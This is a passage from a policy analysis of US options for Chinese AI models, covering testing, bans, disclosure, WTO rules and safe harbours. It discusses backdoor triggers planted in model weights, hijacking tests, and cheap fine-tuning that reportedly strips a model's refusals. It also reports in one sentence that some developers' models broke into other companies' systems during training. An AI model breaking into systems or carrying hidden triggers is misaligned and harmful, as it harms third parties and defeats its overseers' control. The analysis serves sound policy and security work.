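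The chairmen want to bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models in government work, with few waivers, and to bar operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water from using them for high-risk functions. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, according to Smalley. The two proposals can work together if companies that the bars do not cover use the test results as a guide. Federal contractors would gain little from a good result, because the model would still be barred from contract work.

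Systematic evaluation would go well beyond CAISI's current practice of testing prominent models one at a time. It would need a list of widely used models, a schedule for retests and a promise to publish the results. The earlier estimate for testing 25 model families, including rechecks, was $6 million. That is about 0.12% of the roughly $5 billion cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, so even an expensive testing programme would be worthwhile if it slightly reduced the chance of a similar clean-up.

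The chairmen's concern about dependence has some support. DoorDash told them that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost immediately. A ban with a transition of six months to a year would therefore be far less painful than what the telephone companies went through. But companies also need alternatives, and in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

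This is why the chairmen put an American alternative first. They urged Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A better American model would reduce dependence on China without a ban, but buyers would still need to know whether it was safe.

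### How the United States excludes Chinese car software

The clearest American precedent for excluding products by origin is the rule on connected vehicles that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Connected vehicles are passenger cars that can communicate by mobile network, satellite, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Officials feared that a foreign-controlled supplier could collect data about drivers or interfere with cars remotely.

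From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars that contain certain connectivity or automated-driving software from suppliers with specified ties to China or Russia. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new cars with these systems in the United States, even if they build the cars there. As written, this could apply to Volvo, a Swedish company with a factory in South Carolina, because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

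No laboratory has to test the software. The importer or carmaker files a declaration of conformity certifying that it has investigated its supply chain and is not making a prohibited sale. It must keep the supporting records for ten years. The department had also proposed requiring companies to submit bills of materials for their hardware and software, but dropped this from the final rule. A false declaration can lead to heavy penalties.

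In product-testing terms, this is first-party assessment against a requirement about the supplier rather than the product, so a Chinese supplier can't meet it even with a perfect result on a security test. A company can apply for a specific authorization. Officials then consider the risk and how the applicant would reduce it, but no score entitles the applicant to approval.

One of the rule's exemptions covers software that a supplier completed before March 17, 2026, as long as no company with the specified ties to China or Russia maintains or alters it afterwards. The department was therefore more worried about continuing control of software than about where it was written. A downloaded copy of Qwen resembles this exempt software because Alibaba can't change a file on Airbnb's servers, whereas a hosted model resembles the software that the rule bans.

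Another exemption covers open-source software, but Qwen would probably not qualify under the same wording. The exemption requires the software's full source code to be available in human-readable form, and people can't read model weights. It also excludes open-source code that a company has modified for its own products without sharing the result, as Airbnb does when it fine-tunes Qwen.

### What a test cannot settle

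The argument for a ban is that a test cannot show what a supplier will do later. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, so an honest developer could receive an order next year that it cannot refuse or disclose. Britain excluded Huawei from 5G after a decade of inspections, so even close examination may not give a government lasting confidence.

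A developer can also exert control later by changing a model's price or ending its supply, and no test can predict whether it will. The Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

These arguments are strong for hosted models but weaker for downloaded weights. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it if Moonshot withdraws from the American market, though it would miss later improvements. Apart from ordinary defects, the company's main worry is a trigger that somebody planted before the release. Current tests don't reliably find such triggers, so a government that expects sabotage has reason to exclude even a fixed file of weights from a power station's controls, but much less reason to exclude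 it from a program that summarises restaurant reviews.

Opponents of bans reply that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its defects. Among Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's hijacking tests, while DeepSeek's models did badly. Poisoned web text can also end up in American developers' training data, and a ban on Chinese models would not cover American ones with the same faults. Xinhuanet reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training.

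Testing can work better than a ban by origin even if Chinese models are worse on average, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country uses 100 models, 40 of them Chinese, and insecure code is a serious problem in 30 percent of the Chinese models and 15 percent of the others. That makes 12 + 9 = 21 faulty models. A ban on Chinese models would remove 12 of these, along with 28 sound models. A test that catches 80 percent of faulty models and wrongly fails 10 percent of sound ones would remove about 17 faulty models and eight sound ones.

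Suppose the Chinese government has planted a trigger in each of two of the Chinese models, and a laboratory has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. A ban removes both models. The laboratory has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one trigger (1 − 0.9²), so it will probably miss both. The choice between a ban and a test therefore depends heavily on whether the importing government is more worried about ordinary faults or sabotage, and nobody has a good estimate of how common sabotage is.

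Neither approach stops criminals from using the weights. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. In September and October 2026 an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on DeepSeek would not have protected those banks, and it would not protect American banks from the same attacker, so they need better defences whether or not they may use the model.

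### Faster tests or compulsory review

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed assessments within 72 hours because companies adopt new models quickly. A thorough report that appears after a month may reach them after they have built products on the model. Three days would also fit within the 11-day gap that Moonshot planned before publishing Kimi K3's weights.

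A laboratory with its tests ready could do a lot in three days. Suppose a comparison of code written for different customers needs 50,000 responses, each takes 30 seconds, and the laboratory runs 100 at once. The responses would take 50,000 × 30 / 100 = 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. But testers need longer to work out how to get a model's best performance in a complicated attack, and even the partial tests of K3's hacking ability took a week. A three-day assessment could justify a warning, but passing it should not count as certification.

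Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. According to 观察者网, almost the entire US technology industry opposed such restrictions, including the chipmaker Nvidia, and the August exemption was a setback for Amodei. The best argument for the proposal is that a dangerous ability remains dangerous even if the developer gives the model away. Because nobody can recall published weights, a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. A rule for every model would also avoid the unfairness of testing only foreign ones.

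Washington can stop an American developer from publishing weights but cannot stop the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the rule bound only American developers, companies might turn to unreviewed Chinese models, so it would also have to cover cloud companies that offer foreign models and companies that deploy them. Anthropic could benefit from the rule because it sells closed models that compete with free ones, but its argument about published weights, which nobody can recall, is still sound.

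### The case for leaving open weights alone

Twenty-five companies and institutions signed a letter in summer 2026 supporting open-weight models and asking policymakers not to restrict or ban them prematurely, 观察者网 reported. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic did not sign.

Open-weight models have advantages for safety as well as cost. Outside researchers such as FAR.AI can test them without the developer's permission. A hospital or bank can run them on its own computers and keep its data there. Small companies can adapt a model that they could not afford to train. Heavy rules on American open-weight developers could also leave Chinese companies with even more of the open-weight market. Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run models and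 Hugging Face distributes models. Their letter opposes early bans but is compatible with tests of widely used models.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, favours a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies from some kinds of liability if they took specified precautions. For imported models, these could include running the model on domestic servers, testing the altered version, limiting what it can do without human approval and reporting serious failures. A company that skipped the precautions could still use the model but would face the ordinary legal risks.

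A safe harbour would give companies a reason to pay for tests before a government was ready to require them. It would also suit small companies, which often want to know exactly what they have to do. But a company may do only what is on the list. If the list is out of date, customers could lose their right to compensation for a fault that any careful company would have looked for. A safe harbour should therefore expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews it, and should not protect a company that knew about the danger.

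### Warnings and protectionism

Critics say that official warnings about Chinese models are disguised protectionism. The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology. Critics can point to a bill Congress advanced in September 2026 to promote American open-weight models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). They can also point to the House chairmen's first group of recommendations, which is about building an American competitor, and to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's use of results from three DeepSeek models to warn against foreign AI in general.

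Test results can be accurate even if the motives behind them are commercial. CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese model, and outsiders can repeat many of its tests. The charge of commercial bias is more convincing when officials use a measured fault to judge every model from a country. Officials could answer it by publishing their methods, running the same tests on American models and publicising those models' bad results just as widely.

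### What world trade rules require

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop countries from using product rules as hidden trade barriers. Under Article 5, which covers conformity assessment, a country must give foreign suppliers access under conditions no less favourable than those for suppliers of similar products from its own or any other country, "in a comparable situation". The procedure must not be stricter than the country needs for adequate confidence that products meet its rules, taking account of the harm if they do not.

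The country must also carry out assessments promptly, ask only for necessary information, protect trade secrets and charge foreign suppliers fees that are fair relative to what domestic suppliers pay. It should base its procedures on suitable international guides where they exist. If it departs from them in a way that could significantly affect trade, it normally has to notify other members in advance and let them comment. A secret White House framework would not meet that requirement if it were compulsory and applied to traded goods.

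A test for every widely used model would be the easiest to defend. A test for Chinese models alone would need a reason other than their nationality. The United States could argue that Chinese and American developers are not in a comparable situation because American officials can inspect only the American ones. A similar question arose when Ukraine complained that Russia had suspended certificates for Ukrainian railway equipment. Russia considered it unsafe to send inspectors to Ukraine, and the dispute depended partly on whether this put Ukrainian suppliers in a different situation from other suppliers. The argument would be weaker for a test that needs only a model's public weights, since an American laboratory could run it without visiting the developer.

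The agreement covers labels, so disclosure rules can also break it. The United States once required shops to label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained, and the WTO's judges found that the record-keeping gave American meat companies a reason to avoid foreign animals. In 2015 the WTO authorised the two countries to retaliate with about $1 billion a year in trade measures, and Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork. A rule that makes companies trace and publicise only Chinese models would similarly give them a reason to avoid those models, and officials have made clear that they intend this.

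All of this assumes that the agreement covers AI models, which is uncertain because it applies only to goods. A robot or medical scanner containing a model is a good, but WTO members have never agreed on how to classify a downloaded file. The European Union notified other members of its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021, which suggests that it saw a possible effect on trade in goods. The notification did not settle whether the agreement covers model weights supplied on their own.

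A hosted model is more likely to count as a service, which a different WTO agreement covers. That agreement restricts discrimination between foreign countries, but it requires a country to open its market only in the sectors it has promised to open. The United States made broad promises on computer services. In 2005 the WTO's judges ruled against American bans on online gambling from abroad because the United States had promised to admit that service and a complete ban amounted to a limit of zero. China could make the same argument against a ban on DeepSeek's hosted service.

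Bans on government purchases are much less likely to violate WTO rules. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers does not cover specifications for a government's own purchases, and China has not joined the separate WTO agreement that opens government contracts to foreign suppliers.

Governments can also invoke security. The main WTO agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar exception. Lawyers disagree about whether the goods exception also excuses a breach of the agreement on technical barriers. That agreement has no equivalent article, but it does recognise national security as a legitimate aim of product rules.

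WTO panels have not accepted the American position that each country may judge its own security interests. In 2019 a panel decided it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 another rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeal body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling has no binding effect. In practice, a country that excludes Chinese models has more to fear from Chinese retaliation than from a WTO judgment. Other countries could also copy its reasoning and exclude American models, most of which are hosted services that an American provider can change or withdraw.

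### Matching the options to the hazards

A government can combine these measures. It could test widely used base models, require a confidential register of where companies use them, and bar power stations and military systems from using hosted models that a hostile state controls. A ban on every use would be hard to justify unless a government had evidence of sabotage or expected to lose access to models it could not replace.

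| Option | Hazards it addresses best | Hazards it reduces in part | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests of closed American models | Dangerous hacking ability in the models that developers submit | Other faults, if the testers look for them | Almost everything about foreign and open-weight models |
| Compulsory tests of widely used models from any country | Insecure code, easy hijacking and political slant | Dangerous capability and some planted triggers | Later orders from a foreign state, and dependence on a supplier |
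| Disclosure to customers or a regulator | Unknown use of a model that later proves faulty | Transfers of data abroad, if companies must say where a model runs | Faults that nobody has found |
| Ban on government purchases | Sabotage and data leaks by listed developers in government systems | Dependence among contractors | Private use, and faults in domestic models |
| Exclusion from the market by origin | Foreign control of hosted models, and dependence on their providers | Planted triggers, since poisoned web text can also reach domestic models | Criminal use of public weights, and faults in domestic models |
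| Safe harbour for careful companies | Careless deployment | Insecure code and hijacking, if tests are a condition | Deliberate sabotage, and companies that ignore the offer |
| Support for domestic open-weight models | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Data transfers, if companies switch from foreign hosted services | Faults in the domestic models, and criminal use of any public weights |
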